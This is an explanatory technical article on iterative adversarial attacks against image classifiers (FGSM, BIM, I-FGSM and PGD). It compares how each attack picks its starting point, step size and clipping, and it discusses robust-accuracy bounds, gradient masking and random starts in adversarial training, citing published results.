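# BIM, I-FGSM and PGD: how iterative adversarial attacks choose a starting point, step and stay within a perturbation limit

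## The problem all three attacks try to solve

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are closely related procedures for computing such inputs. Researchers run them mostly against image classifiers, to measure how a model behaves under the worst small change to an image rather than under ordinary noise. Work on the subject took shape in 2013, when Biggio and colleagues posed the evasion of a classifier as an optimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example" (Brau, Piras et al., *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

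### The image, the limit and the loss

A classifier takes an input, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Below, x is that list and y is the correct class.

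The perturbation limit, epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm of a change is the size of its largest entry. With ε = 8 under this norm, a pixel value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, regardless of how the other 3,071 values change. All inputs within epsilon of the original make up the norm ball, which is a box for the L-infinity norm. Many papers divide pixel values by 255 and write the same limit as 8/255.

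The box is a convenient substitute for the requirement that the change not alter the picture's true class, and real attackers need not stay inside it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly. They defend such limits as precise enough to test, and think that a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

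To search the box, the attacker needs a number that says how close the classifier is to an error. The usual choice is the loss that trained the network, written L. For most classifiers this is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The model's parameters stay fixed and only the image moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attack as a constrained maximisation:

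maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

A high loss does not always mean an error. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. Below about 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the answer is right. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used an objective that tracks errors directly. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, which is negative when the classifier errs.

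The box contains too many images to check them all. If pixel values must be whole numbers, each of the 3,072 can take up to 17 values, which allows up to about 10^3780 images. Following the gradient uphill doesn't guarantee finding the highest loss either, because the loss rises and falls many times across the box. The climb can end on a local peak, where the gradient gives no information about whether a higher peak exists elsewhere. An exact method would have to find an adversarial example whenever the box contains one and otherwise prove that it contains none. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that this task is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (a standard component that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise), so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. BIM, I-FGSM and PGD are faster than an exact method, but they can miss an adversarial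 example that exists and can't prove that there is none.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the problem easy by replacing the loss with a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry per pixel value, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i increases. For small changes,

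L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term is fixed, so only the sum matters. Each product in it involves a single pixel value, and in a box each pixel value moves independently of the rest, so the attacker can maximise the products one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ goes as far as the limit allows in the direction of gᵢ's sign, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. The best change under the approximation is therefore

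δ = ε · sign(g),

where sign gives +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It costs one gradient computation, a single backward pass through the network.

If three pixel values have gradients 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε = 8, FGSM moves them by +8, −8 and +8. Under the approximation, the loss rises by 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 = 4.96. The third value moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 25 times smaller, because the box limits each value separately. Moving the values in proportion to their gradients, by 8, −1.6 and 0.32, would raise the predicted loss by only about 4.17. An L2 limit instead bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, so moving one value further leaves less room for the others, and the best direction is the gradient itself.

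The small contributions matter because there are so many of them. If the gradient entries have average size m over n pixel values, the predicted rise is εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values even though the limit on each stays the same. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because it changes pixel values without regard to the gradient, so the contributions cancel on average.

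For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, the sign step is the exact solution. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM images with a perturbation limit of 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

### Why one step can miss

In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that FGSM falls short of the true maximum loss by an amount of order ε², where ε is the perturbation limit. Halving the limit reduces this error to roughly a quarter, but at larger limits the error can exceed the gain.

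The three pixel values show how. Suppose the first and third interact, so that the true rise in loss is

0.5δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + 0.02δ₃ − 0.04δ₁δ₃.

The gradients at the original image are the same as before, so FGSM again chooses (+8, −8, +8). The last term now subtracts 2.56, so the loss rises by 2.40 instead of the predicted 4.96. The best point in the box is (+8, −8, −8), where the loss rises by 7.20. FGSM missed it because the third gradient is slightly positive at the start but turns negative once the first pixel value has moved by more than half a unit. An attacker who takes sign steps of size 1 and recomputes the gradient after each would raise the third value once, then lower it on every later step. If the first two values are held at their limits once they reach them, ten such steps reach the best point. A large step can also overshoot when only one pixel value changes. If the slope of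 the loss starts at 0.5 and drops by 0.1 with every unit moved, the loss peaks at a change of 5, and a step of 8 goes past the peak.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, observed the effect on a full-sized network by running FGSM against Google's Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Even at the smallest limits, FGSM halved the share of images for which the model's first guess was right. Raising the limit to 32 changed that share very little, although the larger box contains every image in the smaller one. BIM produced better adversarial images over the same range, so the larger box did contain stronger attacks that FGSM's single step had missed. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed "to be *fast*,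 rather than optimal".

An attacker who repeats the step must make four choices. The search can begin at the unmodified input (a clean start) or at a random point in the norm ball (a random start). Several steps can add up to more than epsilon, so the attack needs a way to keep the result inside the norm ball. The step size, alpha (α), and the number of steps, T, determine how closely the search follows the changing gradient, and their product is the maximum travel, the furthest a pixel value can move during the run. Finally, the attacker can stop after one run or make more runs from new random starts (restarts) and keep any successful result. In their usual L-infinity form, BIM, I-FGSM and PGD all use the sign step but differ in these settings.

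### Attacks with and without the model's gradients

All of the above assumes that the attacker can compute the target model's gradients, which requires its parameters. This is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the parameters can run the same procedure on a substitute model and try the resulting images on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples.

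An attack transferred from another network is usually a weaker test than a white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues measured both on a CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained, meaning that it learned from adversarial examples computed afresh during training. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. White-box PGD with seven steps and ε = 8 reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy of the network, the target's accuracy was 64.2%. When they computed it on a copy trained only on ordinary images, the target's accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the clean figure.

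Uesato and colleagues warn against concluding from the last number alone that the network is almost immune, because the success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume an attacker who knows the whole defence. Resistance to that attacker implies resistance to one who knows less, but not the reverse. In practice, the white-box figure can still be the misleading one when the model's gradients misdirect the attack (gradient masking).

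### What a robust accuracy figure means

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy at a given epsilon as the probability that the classifier gets an input right and keeps the same answer everywhere in the norm ball around it. Evaluators cannot check every point in the ball, so they run an attack on each test image and report the share that the classifier still gets right. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed one may have missed an adversarial example that a better search would find. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those test images, provided that the attack stayed within the limit.

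The same fact also appears in the literature in terms of loss, where the loss an attack reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. When several attacks are combined, an image should therefore count as robust only if it survives all of them. Adding an attack can then lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but it can never make the estimate less accurate.

A network's accuracy under one attack can be much higher than its accuracy under a stronger one. Uesato and colleagues list the defence PixelDefend at 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 under the original kind of evaluation. When they re-tested it, its accuracy fell below 10%. PGD can also overestimate robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits on which a different attack gave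 an upper bound on robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points below PGD's.

Those are old models, and the differences on an ordinary adversarially trained network today are smaller, though still large enough to reorder a ranking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes such a network as a baseline for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It classifies 85.04% of clean images correctly. The remaining figures all describe that one unchanged network:

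| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.96% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks | 44.28% |

Its true robust accuracy on these images is at most 44.28%, and no attack can show how far below that it lies.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. Verification software can sometimes prove that no point in the ball changes the prediction. The share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof is called the certified accuracy, and it is a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives both bounds for two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The first, which was trained to be easier to verify, has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between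 those figures, but its clean accuracy is only 53.69%. The second is an ordinary adversarially trained network with 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack. Its certified accuracy is about zero because the verifier could not finish any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For a network like this, only the attack gives an informative bound, and the true robust accuracy could be close to 41.99% or far below it.

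## The three procedures as their authors published them

BIM, I-FGSM and PGD all run the same loop:

1. Choose a starting image x₀ inside the norm ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.
4. If a pixel value has left its permitted range, clip it to the nearest end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken T steps, then return the last image.

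In symbols, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ),

where ∇L(xₜ, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, computed at xₜ. To run the loop, an attacker has to fix x₀, α and T, and decide whether step 4 is necessary.

### BIM

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method in July 2016, in the paper that contains the Inception v3 experiment described above. They start at the original image, so x₀ = x. Their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and they set α = 1, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. After every step, they clip each pixel value separately:

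Clip(x′) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}},

where x′ is the value after the step and x is the original value. The formula enforces the perturbation limit and the valid pixel range together. With ε = 8, a value of 250 stays between 242 and 255.

The number of steps depends on the limit:

T = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε).

The two expressions are equal at ε = 16, and the second is smaller below that value while the first is smaller above it. The rule gives 10 steps for ε = 8, 20 steps for ε = 16 and 36 steps for ε = 32. At ε = 2 it gives 2.5 steps, which anyone running the attack has to round.

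Kurakin and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic, chosen to give the image enough steps to reach the edge of the norm ball while keeping the amount of computation in their experiments manageable. With α = 1, a pixel value needs ε steps to reach the edge if its gradient never changes sign. The rule adds two steps to that at ε = 8, and four at ε = 16 and above. Each step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo, so a value can take one wrong step at ε = 8, or two at the larger limits, and still reach the edge. In the three-pixel example above, the third value takes one wrong step and reaches −8 on the tenth step, the last one the rule allows.

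The same paper contains a targeted version, the iterative least-likely class method. It lowers the loss for the wrong class with the lowest predicted probability on the original image. The start, step size, number of steps and clipping are the same as in BIM, but the update uses the target class's label instead of the true one and has a minus sign in front of α. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this version for ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are similar and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

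The targeted version was also much stronger on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran both attacks on an Inception v3 network that classified 78.3% of clean images correctly. At ε = 16, its accuracy was 25.9% under BIM and 0.7% under the targeted version. Both attacks searched the same box with the same number of steps, so BIM had missed adversarial examples for at least a quarter of the images.

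### I-FGSM

I-FGSM is another name for BIM's update. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, a report on a contest that Google Brain organised, that people sometimes call BIM "Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM)". All three of BIM's authors co-wrote that report. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, also uses both names for one method. Early papers used other names too. Carlini and Wagner wrote "iterative gradient sign" in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and BIM's authors shortened their own name to "iter. basic" in their second paper.

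Papers that use the name I-FGSM differ in how they set the step size. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) take k steps with α at least ε/k, and project the image onto the norm ball after each one. With this minimum, a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction can travel at least ε and so reach the edge of the ball. BIM's original settings meet the condition, since the minimum at ε = 8 with ten steps is 0.8 and BIM uses 1. When α is larger than the minimum, the steps can add up to more than ε, so the attack needs the projection.

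Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used I-FGSM as the baseline for an attack of their own, which also takes account of the gradients from earlier steps. They write the update without clipping and offer two ways to respect the limit. The attacker can clip as usual, or simply set α = ε/T. The second option works because a pixel value cannot end farther from its original value than the sum of its steps:

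|x_T − x| ≤ α + α + … + α = Tα = ε.

Every intermediate image also lies within the norm ball, because it comes after fewer steps, so clipping to the ball would change nothing. The attack can still push pixels outside the valid range, for instance by raising a value of 250 by 16, so a program has to clip values to between 0 and 255.

Under this convention, a pixel value can reach the perturbation limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. Dong and colleagues ran ten steps at ε = 16 in their main experiments, which gives α = 1.6. If one step goes the other way, the value changes by only 9 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 12.8. BIM takes 20 steps of 1 at the same limit, so a value can still change by 16 if two steps go the other way.

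The convention also ties the step size to the number of steps. Stopping a ten-step run after five steps does not give the result of the five-step attack, which would have used steps of 3.2. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) criticise the convention in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* because an attacker who wants to try several values of T needs a separate run for each. With a fixed α, the first ten steps of a longer run are identical to a ten-step attack from the same starting point.

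Published results for BIM and I-FGSM can also differ by more than these settings explain. Dong and colleagues report that I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 100% of 1,000 images at ε = 16, whereas BIM left the 2016 network with 25.9% accuracy at the same limit. They used only images that their networks classified correctly, which if anything makes a perfect score harder to get. The step size does not explain the gap either, because I-FGSM also reached 100% in another experiment with α = 1, the value that BIM uses. Since the stated attack settings do not account for the gap, a success rate from one paper is a poor guide to how the same update will perform in another group's experiment.

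### PGD

Mądry and colleagues wanted to train a network so that the highest loss anywhere in the norm ball would be as low as possible. To find that highest loss, they used projected gradient descent, which they call the standard method for large-scale constrained optimisation. They cite the second paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio for the update, a multi-step version of FGSM, and describe it as "essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss function". Descent lowers a function, so applying it to −L raises the loss L. The projection is the clipping, which replaces a point outside the box with the nearest point inside it.

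Their printed formula mistakenly takes the gradient at the original image x in every step, whereas the loop above takes it at the current image xₜ. An attack that followed the formula literally would use the same signs in every step. On CIFAR-10, their PGD attack takes 20 steps of 2, which is enough to move every pixel value across the whole box, so with repeated signs it would end at the FGSM image from any starting point (except at pixel values whose gradient is exactly zero). But the network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so their program must have recomputed the gradient at each new image.

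Mądry and colleagues changed the starting point to a random perturbation of the original image. In their experiments on the shape of the loss, they drew the start uniformly from the L-infinity ball, so each pixel value gets its own random change between −ε and +ε.

They kept the sign step and explained that it makes the step size easier to choose. A sign step with α = 2 moves every pixel value by 2, whatever the size of the gradient. A step along the raw gradient would move a value by only 0.000002 for a gradient entry of 0.000001, so a step size that suits one image could be far too small for another. In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues similarly explain that each sign step reaches the edge of a small box around the current image, so the attack progresses quickly even when gradients are small.

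On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues set ε = 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. Some of their MNIST tests used 100 steps, 20 restarts or both. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they set ε = 8 and took 7 steps of 2 during training. Their hardest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of the same size, and they report that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly further. During training they ran the attack only once each time an image came up, since the image would get a new random start the next time.

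The table puts the published settings side by side. Step sizes and distances are on the 0 to 255 scale except for MNIST.

| Attack | Start | Step size α | Steps T | Maximum travel | How the attack stays within ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues | Original image | 1 | min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) | 10 at ε = 8; 20 at ε = 16; 36 at ε = 32 | Clipping after every step |
| I-FGSM, Tramèr and colleagues | Original image | At least ε/T | Free choice | At least ε | Projection after every step |
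| I-FGSM, Dong and colleagues | Original image | ε/T | 10 in the main experiments | ε | Small steps, or clipping |
| PGD on MNIST, ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues | Random point | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | Projection after every step |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, ε = 8, training, Mądry and colleagues | Random point | 2 | 7 | 14 | Projection after every step |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, ε = 8, hardest test, Mądry and colleagues | Random point | 2 | 20 | 40 | Projection after every step |

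### When one attack becomes another

I-FGSM with a single step is FGSM. In Dong and colleagues' convention, T = 1 gives α = ε. In Tramèr and colleagues' convention, α may be larger than ε, but the projection then brings every pixel value back to the edge of the box, which gives the same image. A single step of BIM at its original step size of 1 matches FGSM only when the perturbation limit is also 1.

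Single-step PGD also differs from FGSM, because it computes its one gradient at a random point. Tramèr and colleagues had already proposed a similar attack, which takes a small random step and then a single gradient step from there. Mądry and colleagues cite it as FGSM with random perturbation.

PGD is identical to BIM if it starts at the original image and uses sign steps under the L-infinity norm. Two early software libraries implement the attacks this way. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) reports that its library implements BIM as PGD with the L-infinity norm and no random start. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) says that PGD in CleverHans has the same main parameters as BIM, plus an option to turn on an initial random perturbation.

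Tao and colleagues describe PGD as I-FGSM with clipping and a random start, and point out that the random start makes the clipping necessary. Suppose that ε = 8 and a pixel value starts 6 above its original value. Eight steps of 1 would stay within the limit if they began at the original value, but from this start they can take the pixel to 14 above it.

The random start remains the usual way to tell the attacks apart. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection systems, defines PGD as BIM started from a random point in the norm ball.

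### The older method called projected gradient descent

In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues call the name PGD "somewhat confusing" for two reasons. The term already referred to a more general optimisation method, and it does not distinguish the attack from BIM, which uses the gradient and projects in the same way.

The general method is half a century older than the attack. *On The Strong Convergence of The Gradient Projection Algorithm* (2019) traces it to Goldstein in 1964 and, separately, to Levitin and Polyak in 1966. It minimises a function f over a permitted set Q by repeating

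xₙ₊₁ = P_Q( xₙ − γₙ ∇f(xₙ) ),

where P_Q is projection onto Q and γₙ is the step size, which may change from step to step. The set Q can be a box, but it can also be a ball under the L2 norm or any other closed convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points).

The general projected gradient method steps along the gradient itself, while the PGD attack usually steps along its signs. Tao and colleagues show that a sign step is a gradient step in which each pixel value has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|, because the sign of a nonzero gradient entry gᵢ equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|. That step size grows as the gradient shrinks. Near a peak of the loss, the general method therefore slows down, but the sign step keeps its full length and can jump back and forth across the peak. Suppose the slope of the loss for a single pixel value is 0.5 − δ at a change of δ, so that the peak is at 0.5.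 Gradient steps with a step size of 0.5 move δ from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.375, and on towards the peak. Sign steps of 1 move it back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. Tao and colleagues cite simple convex problems on which sign steps fail to converge, and conclude that PGD's loss is not guaranteed to approach the maximum in the box.

The general method does not require a random start either. It is classically used to minimize a convex function, where every local minimum is also a global one. With suitable step sizes, it approaches the lowest value from any starting point, so a random start has no benefit. A neural network's loss has many local peaks, so two runs on the same image can end at different losses if they start at different points.

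## Choosing the starting point: the original input or a random one

The starting point is the only source of randomness in a PGD run. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that PGD takes through the ball, draws one random point per image, and the 20 steps that follow are all deterministic. So with the other settings fixed, the starting point determines which peak of the loss the run climbs.

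### The two starts defined

A clean start sets x₀ = x. Two runs with the same settings then follow the same path, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

A random start under the L-infinity norm draws a separate number uᵢ for each pixel value, uniformly between −ε and +ε, and sets

x₀ = min{255, max{0, x + u}}.

The limits on u keep the starting image inside the norm ball, and clipping keeps it within the valid pixel range. The average size of uᵢ is ε/2, so with ε = 8 a pixel value starts 4 away from its original value on average. Clipping reduces this displacement near the ends of the range. For a pixel value of 0, half of the draws are negative and get clipped back to 0, so the average falls to 2. This affects most of each MNIST image, which is black background.

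A random start is almost never close to the original image, even though some of its pixel values are. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8, the average of uᵢ² is ε²/3. Clipping aside, the Euclidean distance between the starting image and the original is therefore close to

√(3,072 × 64/3) = 256,

and it varies little from draw to draw. A corner of the box is about 443 away. The original image sits at the exact centre of the box, in a region that random draws practically never reach, so a clean start isn't just one more random start that happened to land in the middle. If the loss has an unusual shape around the original image, only the clean start will meet it at the first step.

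### An example with one pixel

In a simple example, an image has a single pixel value, which an attack can change by any amount d from −8 to 8. The loss is 7 at d = −8, falls linearly to 1 at d = −2, and then rises linearly to 3.5 at d = 8. The classifier errs when the loss is above 5, so adversarial examples exist only where d is below −6.

A clean start is at d = 0, where the loss is 1.5 and rises to the right. Small sign steps move the value to the perturbation limit at d = 8, where the loss is 3.5 and the classifier is still correct. More steps don't help, because the gradient still points outwards. Repeating the run doesn't help either, because it follows the same path each time.

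A random start succeeds if it lands to the left of the valley, between −8 and −2, because the loss there rises towards −8. That stretch covers 6 of the 16 units, so the attack succeeds with probability 37.5%. In the other 62.5% of runs, it ends at d = 8, as it does from the clean start.

If the bottom of the valley moves to d = +2 and the heights at the two ends stay the same, the loss falls from 7 at d = −8 to 1 at d = 2, then rises to 3.5 at d = 8. At d = 0 the loss now rises to the left, so a clean start always reaches −8 and succeeds. A single random start succeeds only if it lands to the left of +2, which has probability 10/16, or 62.5%.

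Neither start is better on every input. If a test set contained equal numbers of both kinds of image, the clean start would fool the classifier on half of them, and so would the random start on average, since (6/16 + 10/16)/2 = 1/2. Two attacks can therefore give the same robust accuracy while failing on different images. An evaluator who ran both attacks on each image would find adversarial examples for about 69% of this test set.

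### Why the gradient at the original input can mislead

In the one-pixel example, the gradient at the original value correctly gives the slope of the loss nearby, but the clean start fails because following that slope leads to the lower peak. The loss can also bend so sharply at the original input that the gradient there doesn't describe even the immediate surroundings.

Suppose that the loss rises steadily towards d = −8, except in a narrow ripple between −0.1 and 0.1, where it rises to the right. FGSM uses the gradient at 0 and moves to +8, the wrong end. BIM with steps of 2 moves to +2, where the gradient points left, then back to 0, and repeats this for the rest of the run. With the same steps from a random start, the attack gets stuck in this cycle only if it starts or lands in the ripple, which happens for about 6% of starting values. From the rest, it reaches −8. In real images, the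 other pixel values change at the same time, so the attack rarely returns to exactly the same image.

Training can create this kind of curvature. A network trained on single-step adversarial examples can lower its training loss either by becoming robust throughout the norm ball or by curving the loss surface around each training image so that a single gradient step produces a harmless change. Tramèr and colleagues showed that both outcomes minimise the training objective, and found signs of the second, undesirable one in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet.

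On 1,000 test images, a single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached against an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% against the adversarially trained network. The gradient at the original images was larger on the trained network, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10 on the ordinary one, but it was less useful to the attack. Images computed on an undefended Inception v4 also fooled the trained network more often (36.3% error) than images computed from its own gradients (26.6%). A white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack is a strong sign of gradient masking.

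Very confident predictions cause a separate problem. If zⱼ is the score of class j and pⱼ its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

Σ pⱼ (∇zⱼ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes j.

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, every pⱼ in this sum is tiny, and so is the gradient. A sign step has the same length for any nonzero gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic this would not matter. But computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits and round anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than about 104, all the wrong-class probabilities become exactly zero. The gradient is then zero too, so an attack that starts from the original input never moves.

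A random start fixes the vanishing gradient only if the model happens to be less confident at the new point, and random noise often barely lowers the model's confidence. Changing the objective is more reliable. The gradient of the score difference that Uesato and colleagues used has no factor pⱼ, so it does not vanish for this reason.

A clean start cannot work with some objectives. For example, an attacker might try to maximise the difference between the model's output on the changed image and its output on the original. That difference has its minimum, zero, at the original image, so a smooth measure of it has zero gradient there. Any small random displacement is enough for the attack to start making progress.

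### A random step before a single gradient step

If the misleading gradient is confined to a small region around the original image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used this idea in their R+FGSM attack. It first moves every pixel value up or down at random, with equal probability, by a fixed amount α, and then takes one FGSM step of size ε − α from there. The two steps change each pixel value by at most ε in total, so the result stays within the norm ball without projection.

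For ImageNet they used a targeted version, R+Step-LL, whose gradient step lowers the loss for the class the model considers least likely. They set ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, and compared it on 10,000 images with two attacks that start from the original image. Step-LL takes one full-length gradient step, and the other attack takes two gradient steps. The table gives the share of images on which the model's first guess was wrong.

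| Network | One gradient step, clean start | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

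The random step made the single-step attack stronger on all five networks, even though it used half of the perturbation limit without following the gradient. A pixel value ends at the limit if its random and gradient steps go in the same direction, and returns to its original value if they go in opposite directions. The average change per pixel value is therefore only ε/2, half that of the ordinary single step.

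The gain was far larger on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where the error rate rose from 26.6% with the ordinary single step to 64.8%. The network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, so the ordinary step had added only 4.6 percentage points, and a test using that attack alone would have made the network seem nearly immune.

The last two columns show how useful the gradient at the original image is for choosing the first move. Both attacks make two moves of the same length and compute their last gradient away from the original image, but the first move is random in one attack and follows the gradient at the original image in the other. Following the gradient was better by 6.3 to 13.6 percentage points on the three undefended networks and by 4.1 points on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, it was 6.5 points worse than moving in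 a random direction, which Tramèr and colleagues call surprising.

The effect also depended on how the network had learned. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples computed on other models as well as on their own, two gradient steps beat the random step again. Their experiment covers attacks with only one or two gradients, though. A 20-step BIM attack computes 19 of its gradients away from the original image, so one bad first step should cost it much less, unless later steps lead back to the same region. (The random step has a cost when the attacker lacks the target's gradients, because it makes the images transfer less well.)

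### Random starts in adversarial training

A defender faces the same choice when generating adversarial examples for training. Seven-step PGD computes seven gradients per image, so a single-step attack that trained equally robust networks would take much less computation. Tramèr and colleagues tried R+FGSM for this purpose on MNIST, but the random step did not stop the network from learning to resist only the training attack. After 100 passes through the training data, the network had more than 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

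Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got better results by drawing the starting point uniformly from the whole norm ball and taking a gradient step of size ε instead of ε/2. When they tested this draw and R+FGSM's with both step sizes on MNIST, the uniform draw brought the largest improvement, while the longer step didn't seem to help on its own. Their version also gave consistent results across training runs, whereas R+FGSM's results varied widely. Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2020) found that, without it, the loss could be lower after the training attack than before because the step had overshot, and accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to nearly zero even on training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that the randomness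 itself is unimportant and that a random start helps mainly by making the final change smaller. With ε = 8, FGSM changes each pixel value by 8, but a uniform start followed by a step of 8 and clipping gives an average change of 6, because values that start on the side opposite the step's direction don't reach the limit. A smaller change cannot be the whole explanation on MNIST, however, because R+FGSM's average change is only 4 and it trained less reliably.

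### How much the start changes a full attack

Papers commonly justify PGD's random start as a way to avoid getting stuck on a low peak. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), for example, says that it helps the attack escape local optima and makes PGD the more robust of the two methods. The one-pixel example shows that a random start can help the attack avoid a low peak but can also lead it to one. Finding out which is more common on real networks requires measurement.

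*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two starting points on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. With seven steps and a limit of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 43.2% under PGD from a random start and 43.27% from the original input. The difference of 0.07 percentage points is about seven of the 10,000 test images. By comparison, replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in the first section by 4.84 points.

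The gap is also about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Yang and colleagues ran random-start PGD five times on each of 19 combinations of network and perturbation limit, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.010 to 0.143 percentage points. They chose step sizes by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the strongest attack, but they do not state whether the two starts used the same step size, so part of this small gap could come from a difference in step size.

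The same experiment included two attacks that step along the raw gradient instead of its sign. Both were slightly stronger from a clean start, by 0.16 and 0.03 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sign-based PGD benefits from a random start and raw-gradient attacks from a clean one. The differences are small and come from a single network, so they only weakly support a general rule.

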